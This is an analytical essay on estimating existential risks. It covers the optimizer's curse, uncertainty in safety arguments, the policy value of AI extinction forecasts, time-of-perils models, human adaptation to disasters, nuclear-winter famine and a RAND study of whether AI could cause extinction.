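In 2026 titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. The true risks follow a power law with a density exponent of 2 and a floor of 1 in 10 million, below which the researcher would dismiss a threat as trivial. The chance that a randomly chosen threat has a true risk of at least x is then

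P(risk ≥ x) = 10^(−7) / x

so a threat ten times as dangerous is ten times as rare. The researcher's estimate of each threat is

estimate = true risk × 10^e

where e comes from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds of estimates therefore fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. titotal based that spread on the disagreement among experts.

Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000. The researcher typically gave that threat about a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity, when the real figure was around 1 in a million. In one run, the top estimate was 6.64% and the true probability was 0.00002%.

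titotal then varied the assumptions.

| Change to the simulation | Effect on the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats, not 100 | Overestimate falls to about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | Overestimate rises to about a million times |
| Exponent of 4, not 2 | Little change |
| Exponent of 1.5 | Moderately smaller overestimate |
| Standard deviation one order of magnitude larger or smaller | About 100 times more or less |
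| Researcher underestimates every threat 1,000-fold on average | Still about 10 times too high |
| All settings chosen to weaken the curse | Can become an underestimate |
| All settings chosen to strengthen it | About a trillion times too high |

The number of threats is hard to determine. Ord's table has ten rows, but titotal argues that dangers researchers briefly considered and dismissed should also count, because a different rough calculation might have put them on the list.

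Another run mixed 50 well-studied threats, whose estimates were off by about one order of magnitude, with 50 speculative ones, whose estimates were off by about two orders. The highest-ranked speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the highest-ranked well-studied one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord estimates that AI poses 100 times the risk of nuclear war, so titotal suggests that if Ord is much less certain about AI, he could reasonably end up ranking nuclear war higher.

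### What the simulation implies for an estimate of 1%

The factor of 60,000 describes the winner of a typical ranking. A reader who meets an estimate of 1% wants to know something slightly different, which is what the true risk is likely to be given that number. Under titotal's default settings, each possible true risk x gets a weight proportional to

x^(−2) × exp(−[log₁₀(0.01 / x)]² / 8)

The power of x describes how common threats of a given size are, and the exponential describes how likely such a threat is to produce an estimate of 1%. If the true risk is 1 in a million, an estimate of 1% is too high by four orders of magnitude. Errors that large are unusual, but on a scale of powers of ten, threats of that size are 10,000 times as common as threats of 1%. Multiplying how common each threat is by how likely it is to produce the estimate makes the tiny risk about 1,350 times as likely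 an explanation as a real risk of 1%.

Across all the possibilities, the median true risk is about 1 in 2.9 million. The mean is 34 times as high, at about 1 in 85,000, because there's a small chance that the estimate was roughly right.

For most decisions, the mean is the number to use. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a hazard's true risk is 1 in a million and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. The median is 1 in a million, but the mean, which is the overall chance of disaster, is about 1 in 10,000. Planning by the median would therefore understate the danger a hundredfold, because nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. Using the mean weakens titotal's result but doesn't remove it, since a mean of 1 in 85,000 is still 850 times lower than the original 1%.

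The floor matters much more. With a floor of 1 in 10 million, only one threat in 100,000 has a true risk of 1% or higher, so the chance that any of the 100 threats is that dangerous is about 0.1%. An estimate that is often wrong by a factor of 100 can't raise that chance by much. The table shows what an estimate of 1% implies under other settings.

| Floor | Typical error | Median true risk | Mean true risk |
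|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2 orders of magnitude | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 85,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 orders of magnitude | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 920 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 order of magnitude | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,100 |

titotal says that the floor has no effect on the size of the curse. This is right about the ratio between the top estimate and the truth, as long as estimates stay below 100%, because raising the floor raises both. It isn't right about how far to cut a particular estimate. Raising the floor from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 makes the mean for the same 1% over 90 times as high.

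Nobody has measured the floor, but titotal set it so that the simulated estimates would resemble published ones, which rules out some settings. With errors of two orders of magnitude and a floor of 1 in 10,000, about four of the 100 threats would get an estimate of 100%, which doesn't happen in any serious list. The settings in the last row of the table avoid this problem. They produce a typical top estimate of about 2%, close to the 3% or so from titotal's settings, but their mean for a 1% estimate is nearly 80 times as high as titotal's. So a realistic-looking list can't show which settings are correct.

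If the threats and errors are independent, an estimate of 1% needs the same correction whether it was the highest of 100 or the researcher looked at only one threat, because in this model the correction depends on how rare large risks are. It therefore applies to people who give a probability for AI alone, even though they might say that they avoid the curse because they never ranked anything. titotal mostly answers them by saying that other people's rankings drew their attention to AI, but the rarity of large risks is a simpler answer.

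### Objections to the simulation

titotal is candid about the weakest assumption, which is the power law for true risks. The disaster records that support it compare small earthquakes with large earthquakes, or small terrorist attacks with large ones. They don't compare earthquakes with AI. Nobody can check the distribution either, since no threat has ever reached the outcome in question. The size of the errors is also a guess, because experts' disagreement doesn't measure how far they are from the truth.

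The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A researcher who is too gloomy about everything will overestimate every threat on the list without changing their order. titotal expects such shared errors to weaken the curse and correlation among the true risks to strengthen it. The net result, titotal thinks, is most likely a smaller overestimate.

Different groups keep ranking AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as the top threats, whereas their rankings ought to differ if chance errors decided them. But titotal replies that the groups aren't independent, because people who worry about extinction read and hire one another, so an early mistake about AI could have spread through all of them. That's possible, so their agreement proves little, but the same view could also have spread this way if the early writers had been right.

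A forecaster may also have made the correction already. The simulation treats every estimate as uncorrected and as likely to be too high as too low, whatever its size. But someone who starts from a low base rate and raises it only as far as the evidence justifies has already allowed for the rarity of large risks, and cutting that estimate again would count that rarity twice. titotal looked for signs that people who estimate existential risks make such an allowance and found none. The charity evaluator GiveWell does make such adjustments, and it cut its estimate of the benefits of deworming by a factor of about eight because the figure relied heavily on a single trial.

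## Doubt about the model, and what it justifies doing

The optimizer's curse is a reason to lower a high estimate of risk, but doubt about the reasoning behind a low estimate can also be a reason to raise it. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the scientists missed something is probably far higher than one in a billion.

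The total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In words, it is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is also 1 in 1,000, then

P(X) = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−6

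or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so a more precise version of the same calculation would hardly help.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

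Mistakes can also come from the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody then knew about radioactive heating.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people feared that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars. One team used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

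The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk they calculated. Five years after the collider started, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the physicists had overlooked the observation selection effect. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the oversight as a proven flaw that experts had missed. But if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, survival was good evidence of safety all along, and the error may have been in Tegmark and Bostrom's correction instead.

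The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was black holes. The physicists Giddings and Mangano argued that these would evaporate, that any that didn't probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and that any kind able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument provides some protection if the ones before it fail. Mangano also mentioned a probability below 10^−40 in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). With a probability that small, the first term of the formula is negligible, and the total depends on what happens if the physicists are wrong.

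Ord and colleagues calculated how small that second term had to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, the total risk must stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low figure without further argument.

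That may be too severe. A mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless isn't in itself evidence that they are dangerous, since many bad safety arguments are about safe things. But the case shows how much the overall risk estimate depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part to estimate.

### Where the remaining risk comes from

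An engineer who finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge can fall back on how often similar bridges collapse. For a new technology, the fallback would be whatever a reasonable person believed before hearing the argument, and people disagree widely about that. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is mostly of this kind.

The formula can also lower a high estimate. Suppose someone argues for a 10% chance of extinction, the argument has a 30% chance of being sound, and the risk is 0.1% if it isn't. The total is

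(0.10 × 0.30) + (0.001 × 0.70) = 0.0307

or about 3.1%. The table shows how the result changes with the risk under a flawed argument.

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is sound | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 10% | 30% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 17% |

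The last row is a warning to critics, because a danger can be real even when the argument for it is bad. Doubt alone also can't lower a high estimate very far. In the example, the total can't fall below 3%, even if there is no risk when the argument is unsound. To get from 10% to 0.01%, a critic must be at least 99.9% sure that the argument is unsound. A low estimate is much more sensitive to doubt, since a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for it is unsound can multiply it by a thousand.

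This asymmetry is easy to abuse, because nobody can prove that any activity is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel. This is sensible, but the reply then depends on which mechanisms count as plausible. Critics can also count a doubt twice. Carlsmith's percentages for each step towards an AI catastrophe already include his doubts about that step, so a critic needs some further doubt to justify discounting his total.

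Some analysts would rather report their ignorance separately. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A forecaster who went by the three visible sides alone might say 1 in 3.

Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers for AI: how certain they are of catastrophe, how certain they are that there won't be one, and how much they don't know. Someone who gives a 25% probability might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. Or they might be 0.1% certain of catastrophe and 0.3% certain of safety, with the other 99.6% being ignorance. The usual surveys can't distinguish these very different opinions. But a government deciding whether to pay for a precaution would still need a way to weigh the 99.6%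 ignorance.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has no comparable record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by combining data on thousands of small impacts with the physics of dust and sunlight, but nobody has such a theory for how AI will develop or how governments will manage it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

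A good track record wouldn't settle the matter either, because a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks enormously and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better, and under another it would take about a trillion.

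Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If both answered the same questions, and all of them concerned events with a true chance below 1%, fewer than 2,000 questions would usually be enough under the first rule. So researchers could test whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general. They would still have to show that the result applied to extinction by AI, which is unlike any event they could include in the test.

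Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number without a method behind it isn't one. They favor policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to *increase* the risk. Englander, a reader who commented on the essay, asked how they could know restrictions would do that if the future is so uncertain, and whether policies should also do well if the risk is high. They have at most a partial answer, that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That principle is about freedom and has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. People who never agreed to a dangerous technology could appeal to a similar principle.

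Another commenter pointed out that a forecast of extinction by AI already includes a guess about the precautions people will take. If people were certain to deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be almost zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. A government needs to know how the risk would change if it acted, which it can't learn from a single probability.

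*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities by pointing to the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. They had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and it rests on some judgment about the risk. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and no one has evidence nearly that direct about superintelligent AI.

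The economist Tyler Cowen made a bolder argument from uncertainty, writing that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that people should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander criticised this in 2023 in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but he argues that this would be a terrible reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want also wouldn't show that the chance of their killing everyone was 1%.

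Alexander's reply succeeds against anyone who concludes from "we can't predict this" that "it will be fine", but it doesn't support his own estimate of 33%. He also says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%, but AI killing everyone, making everyone rich and changing very little can't each have a 50% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor never claim that AI is safe, so they don't commit the fallacy of inferring safety from uncertainty. They come close when they reject restrictions outright, because that advice is good only if the risk is low or the restrictions wouldn't work.

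### False alarms and harmful precautions

In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if

p × f × L > C

where p is the chance of the disaster, f is the share of that risk the precaution would remove, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution, measured in the same units as L. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of some extinction risk, and count only the 8 billion people alive now. If the risk is 1%, the policy saves 8 million lives on average. If the risk is 0.01%, it saves 80,000. A policy that did as much harm as 1 million deaths would be justified in the first case and disastrous in the second, so it does matter if a forecaster is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

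The formula also implies that most good precautions against rare disasters will look unnecessary afterwards. If each of 100 separate threats has a 1% chance of happening, about 99 of the alarms will be false, and it could still be right to act on all of them. Critics who list false alarms therefore need to show what people did in response and what harm or expense it caused. In 1976 the United States vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after several hundred of them developed a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The opposite mistake happened at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. Alexander recalls doctors who dismissed quarantines because there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied it.

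A precaution can also create a new danger. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Ord thinks that research into deflection would be a bad idea for this reason. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which American leaders justified by the possibility of a nuclear attack. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warned in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that fear of extinction could lead people to accept worldwide surveillance or sweeping emergency powers. They also objected to letting a small and unrepresentative group of researchers decide which dangers justify such measures. Kemp also thinks that scientists neglect the worst climate outcomes and wants more research on catastrophe, but he doesn't trust frightened governments to respond well.

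### Whether warnings make people give up

Pinker also thinks talk of doom breeds fatalism, since people who believe humanity is finished have little reason to make sacrifices for it. He cited a 2013 survey in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley later published. About half of the respondents agreed that the world's future looks grim, so people have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. But almost 80% agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. At least a quarter must have agreed with both statements, so people can be gloomy and still want to act. The survey can't show whether warnings caused either attitude.

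The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, replied that Pinker had misrepresented the researchers he criticised, many of whom study extinction because they think humanity can prevent it. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it doesn't show how their warnings affect a teenager who reads only the headlines.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a theoretical reason to expect something like fatalism. People who might die before enjoying a future benefit have a reason to prefer benefits now. If they care about their descendants, having children partly makes up for the risk of their own death, but nothing makes up for extinction. A family of constant size that values every generation equally would therefore discount future benefits by the yearly risk of extinction, as Stern did. A benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value if the risk is 0.1%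 a year, but only 61% if it is 1%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who become convinced of a high extinction risk will invest less for the long term, including in preventing extinction. But this assumes that the risk is fixed. An investment that reduced the risk would also make people more likely to survive to enjoy later benefits, which is a reason to invest more, so the model explains lower saving for retirement better than it explains lower spending on prevention.

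### Why a higher risk might not make prevention more valuable

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that reducing the risk of extinction is not always more valuable when the risk is high. The argument for this surprising conclusion does not rely on impatience.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that each century has the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

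v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people can remove a fraction f of this century's risk, but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century, worth v, and then the same future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth v/r. The value of the reduction is therefore

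(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

The r cancels because, when the risk is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more extinctions but each rescued future is shorter, and the two effects balance exactly.

| Risk per century | Extra chance of survival if people halve this century's risk | Value of surviving this century | Value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5 centuries | Half a century |
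| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50 centuries | Half a century |
| 0.1% | 0.05 percentage points | 1,000 centuries | Half a century |

If people can cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points rather than a fixed fraction, prevention is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Thorstad also considers lowering the risk in every future century at once. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in all of them, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

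He disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than anything else, such as fighting poverty. His result isn't evidence that high estimates of extinction risk are wrong, and it doesn't make a high risk unimportant to people alive now. In the model, the share of the benefit that falls in the present century equals the risk, r, so it is a fifth at 20% and a fiftieth at 2%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should therefore still worry more about a higher risk.

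### If the danger is temporary

Defenders who care about the distant future mostly answer that the risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid it. If they get through, the risk falls and they may last for a very long time. Thorstad calculates how this would change his result. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing 10% of this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

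| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the dangerous period is short and the future after it is very safe, prevention is enormously valuable again, and it is worth more when the present risk is higher, as intuition suggests. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the same 10% cut is worth 16 centuries when the present risk is 20%, but only about 2 when it is 2%. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't reach safety, and the value falls back to f × v.

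Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short or that the risk after it will be low enough. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and prudent, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk down. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, when people mostly fear new technologies, and better technology could bring worse dangers. He sets aside another argument, which he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by giving one authority the power to manage every such risk.

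These arguments can matter even to someone who doubts them. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays constant, so that a 10% cut is worth 0.1 centuries, and a 1% chance of the best case in the table, where the same cut is worth 160. The average is 1.7 centuries, 17 times the value under constant risk. Ord and colleagues reasoned the same way about the colliders, where an unlikely error in the model can account for most of the answer. Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would give prevention astronomical value on many assumptions. Defenders may not need to rely on chances that small. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Nick Beckstead's view that, with so much uncertainty, it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. A defender who does rely on a one-in-a-million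 chance is no longer arguing from a high risk of extinction, and has to explain why governments should base what they do now on such an unlikely future.

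## How well people adapt to catastrophe

Critics also say that forecasters assume people won't adapt as a disaster unfolds. Julian Simon, who won the bet with Ehrlich over metal prices, gave the best-known explanation of why people do adapt.

In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Simon argued that shortages push people to find solutions. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers use less of it, sellers look for more, and anyone who invents a substitute can get rich. Most attempts fail, but one success may be enough, and Simon thought people usually ended up better off than if the shortage had never happened. One of his examples is ivory, which was so expensive in the 1860s that an American maker of billiard balls offered $10,000 for a replacement. The search led to celluloid, an early plastic.

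Rising prices only solve a shortage if they rise early enough for inventors to develop a solution, and if the people in need have money. Farmers have no financial reason to grow more rice for a starving family that can't pay for it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, the food supply was only slightly below normal, but prices had risen beyond what rural labourers could pay. Some hazards also don't affect prices until it's too late to prepare. For example, nobody can make much money today from a vaccine against a germ that doesn't exist yet.

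### What the Green Revolution needed

The Green Revolution is the best evidence for Simon's view and the main reason the famines Ehrlich predicted didn't happen. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug and his colleagues crossed Mexican wheat with a short Japanese variety. The shorter plants could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, so farmers could give them much more fertiliser. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that high-yielding varieties raised crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010.

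Prices helped, because farmers adopted the new wheat quickly once they could profit from it. But Borlaug had started work in Mexico in 1944, over twenty years before India's bad harvests, and the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government had paid for the research. India's government then subsidised fertiliser, expanded irrigation and guaranteed farmers a minimum price. American grain fed people in the meantime. The rescue depended on ingenuity, as Simon said, but also on research begun decades earlier and a state able to distribute seed. It also depended on a foreign country with food to spare, and there would be none in a disaster that hit every country at once.

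### Deaths from weather disasters

Formetta and Feyen (2019) measured adaptation more broadly in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*. They used an insurer's records of floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and cold spells from 1980 to 2016, and divided deaths by the number of people exposed so that population growth wouldn't distort the trend. Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the average death rate fell by a factor of 6.5, and economic losses as a share of the output exposed fell by a factor of nearly five. Poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones but remained considerably more vulnerable.

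Bangladesh is a good example of adaptation. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, and another killed about 140,000 in 1991. After the country built thousands of shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings, a very strong cyclone in 2007 killed fewer than 5,000. The next year, a cyclone killed over 130,000 people in neighbouring Myanmar, where many villagers got little useful warning and the military government obstructed foreign aid.

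These results are a serious problem for forecasts of future deaths that apply today's death rates to future weather. They are weaker evidence about extinction. People learned to survive cyclones because cyclones kept coming and each left most of the country alive to prepare for the next. Also, no weather disaster in the study's 37 years killed even 1% of humanity, and a ten-year average can depend mostly on a few very deadly events.

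### How much farmers can offset

The evidence from farming is less encouraging. In *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, Hultgren and colleagues (2025) collected yield data for maize, soya, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. These crops supply two-thirds of the world's crop calories.

Most earlier researchers had assumed either that farmers wouldn't adapt or that they would adapt perfectly. Hultgren and colleagues estimated what farmers actually do. If a heatwave hits two similar regions and one loses less of its crop, they take the smaller loss as a sign of adaptation. They don't need to know whether the farmers changed their seed, watering or planting dates. They then projected these responses into a warmer future. Viglione (2025) reports the results for moderate emissions at the end of the century in *Staple crops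 yields face ‘substantial losses’ in warming world*.

| Region | Loss without adaptation | Loss with adaptation and income growth | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 12.7% | 11.2% | 12% |
| Africa | 16% | 11.6% | 28% |
| North America | 21.0% | 20.8% | 1% |

Hultgren and colleagues found that adaptation and income growth would avoid 34% of the loss under very high emissions. That figure is easy to quote out of context, because it applies only to the old worst-case scenario, which climate modellers have since dropped as implausible.

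Rich farming regions fare badly because their farmers have chosen varieties that yield the most in mild weather. Switching to hardier varieties would reduce that yield every year. Rice loses the least, about 1%, partly because it benefits from warmer nights. Across all six crops, each degree of warming removes about 120 kilocalories per person per day. Andrew Hultgren told Viglione that 3 °C of warming would be like everyone giving up breakfast.

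Jyoti Singh, a crop modeller at Columbia University who wasn't involved, pointed out that a model built on past data can't cover every possible future. This matters for Simon's argument because the estimate covers the ways farmers already cope with heat, but not a new invention as important as dwarf wheat. Minoli, Jägermeyr and colleagues (2022) simulated what farmers could do in *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods*, and their results are more hopeful. The two results are compatible, because farmers often don't do everything that would help.

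Farmers can also plough new land. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions*, estimate that making up for lost yields under moderate emissions would expand the world's cropland by about 1.2 million square kilometres, or 8%. Much of that land would come from forests and grasslands. Clearing forest releases carbon dioxide, so this would add to warming.

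In the tropics, farmers may have to change crops altogether. Heikonen, Heino and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes*, mapped the climates that suit 30 food crops. Warming of 2 °C would leave 10% to 31% of current low-latitude production in places that no longer suit the crop, and 3 °C would leave 20% to 48%. Farmers may be able to avoid this loss by growing something else, but at 3 °C the choice of suitable crops would shrink on 56% of the world's cropland.

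An 11% fall in crop yields could leave hundreds of millions of people hungry, but it would be very far from causing extinction. About a third of the world's crop calories go to animals. If people ate more of those crops themselves, humanity as a whole could survive the loss, though poor people might not be able to afford the food.

### Famine after a nuclear war

In a nuclear winter, the loss of food would be much larger and faster. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated the climate with several amounts of soot, then used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries.

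| War | Soot, millions of tonnes | Killed directly | Starved by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

News reports usually quote the 5.3 billion figure without its assumptions. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to survive while everyone else gets nothing. They counted half the grain now fed to livestock as food for people, but left out emergency foods such as seaweed and the possibility that farmers would switch to hardier crops, move their fields to warmer places or build greenhouses. So the figure is a conditional projection, like the 1.4 million Ebola cases. Even on these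 assumptions, roughly a billion people would survive, since the calculation used the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion.

In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Rivers and colleagues (2024) assumed instead that countries would keep trading, cooperate and quickly change what they grew and ate. Under those assumptions, many of the famine deaths could be prevented, and possibly all of them. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Jehn and colleagues (2024) calculated that within 9 to 14 months seaweed farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs. Most of the seaweed would have to become animal feed and fuel, because it contains too much iodine for people to eat that much safely.

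Estimates range from zero deaths to over 5 billion, depending on how people respond. To prevent all deaths, governments that have just fought a nuclear war would have to share food and build a new industry within about a year, which nobody has ever done. The highest estimate assumes that hungry people would try almost nothing new for two years, which is also hard to believe. The amount of soot is uncertain too. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from a smaller war and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

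In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing scenarios*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) compared 38 island countries and judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. Australia and New Zealand already grow far more food than their people eat, and the surrounding ocean would make the cold less severe. But keeping a modern economy running takes more than food. New Zealand, for example, closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its tractors and trucks depend on imported fuel.

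### Survival and recovery

Even if people on a few islands survived a nuclear winter, they might never rebuild a civilisation. Archaeologists have some evidence on recovery. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris and colleagues (2024) used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to population in 16 regions over the last 30,000 years. Populations that had been through frequent downturns were better at resisting and recovering from later ones. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other societies but also tended to recover better. This is encouraging, but the downturns were regional, so people could often get seed, animals or new settlers from elsewhere.

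After the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the ability to write for roughly 400 years, and regained it with outside help, by adapting the Phoenicians' alphabet. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no outsiders to help. But people live in such different ways that one disaster is unlikely to wipe them all out, which helps protect the species. In Greenland, for example, the Norse settlers died out or left in the 15th century, while the Inuit, who lived by hunting seals and whales, stayed.

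Survivors who lost farming would probably get it back. People invented it independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, and survivors would already have domesticated crops and animals. Industry, however, began only once, in Britain, with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of the most accessible coal. Unlike the British of 1700, survivors would have books and scrap metal left by an industrial society, and would know that its machines are possible. With only one industrial revolution to study, nobody can say much about how likely a second would be.

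### RAND's attempt to design an extinction

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

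The hypothesis held up best for nuclear war. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects that some people would survive and could eventually rebuild the population.

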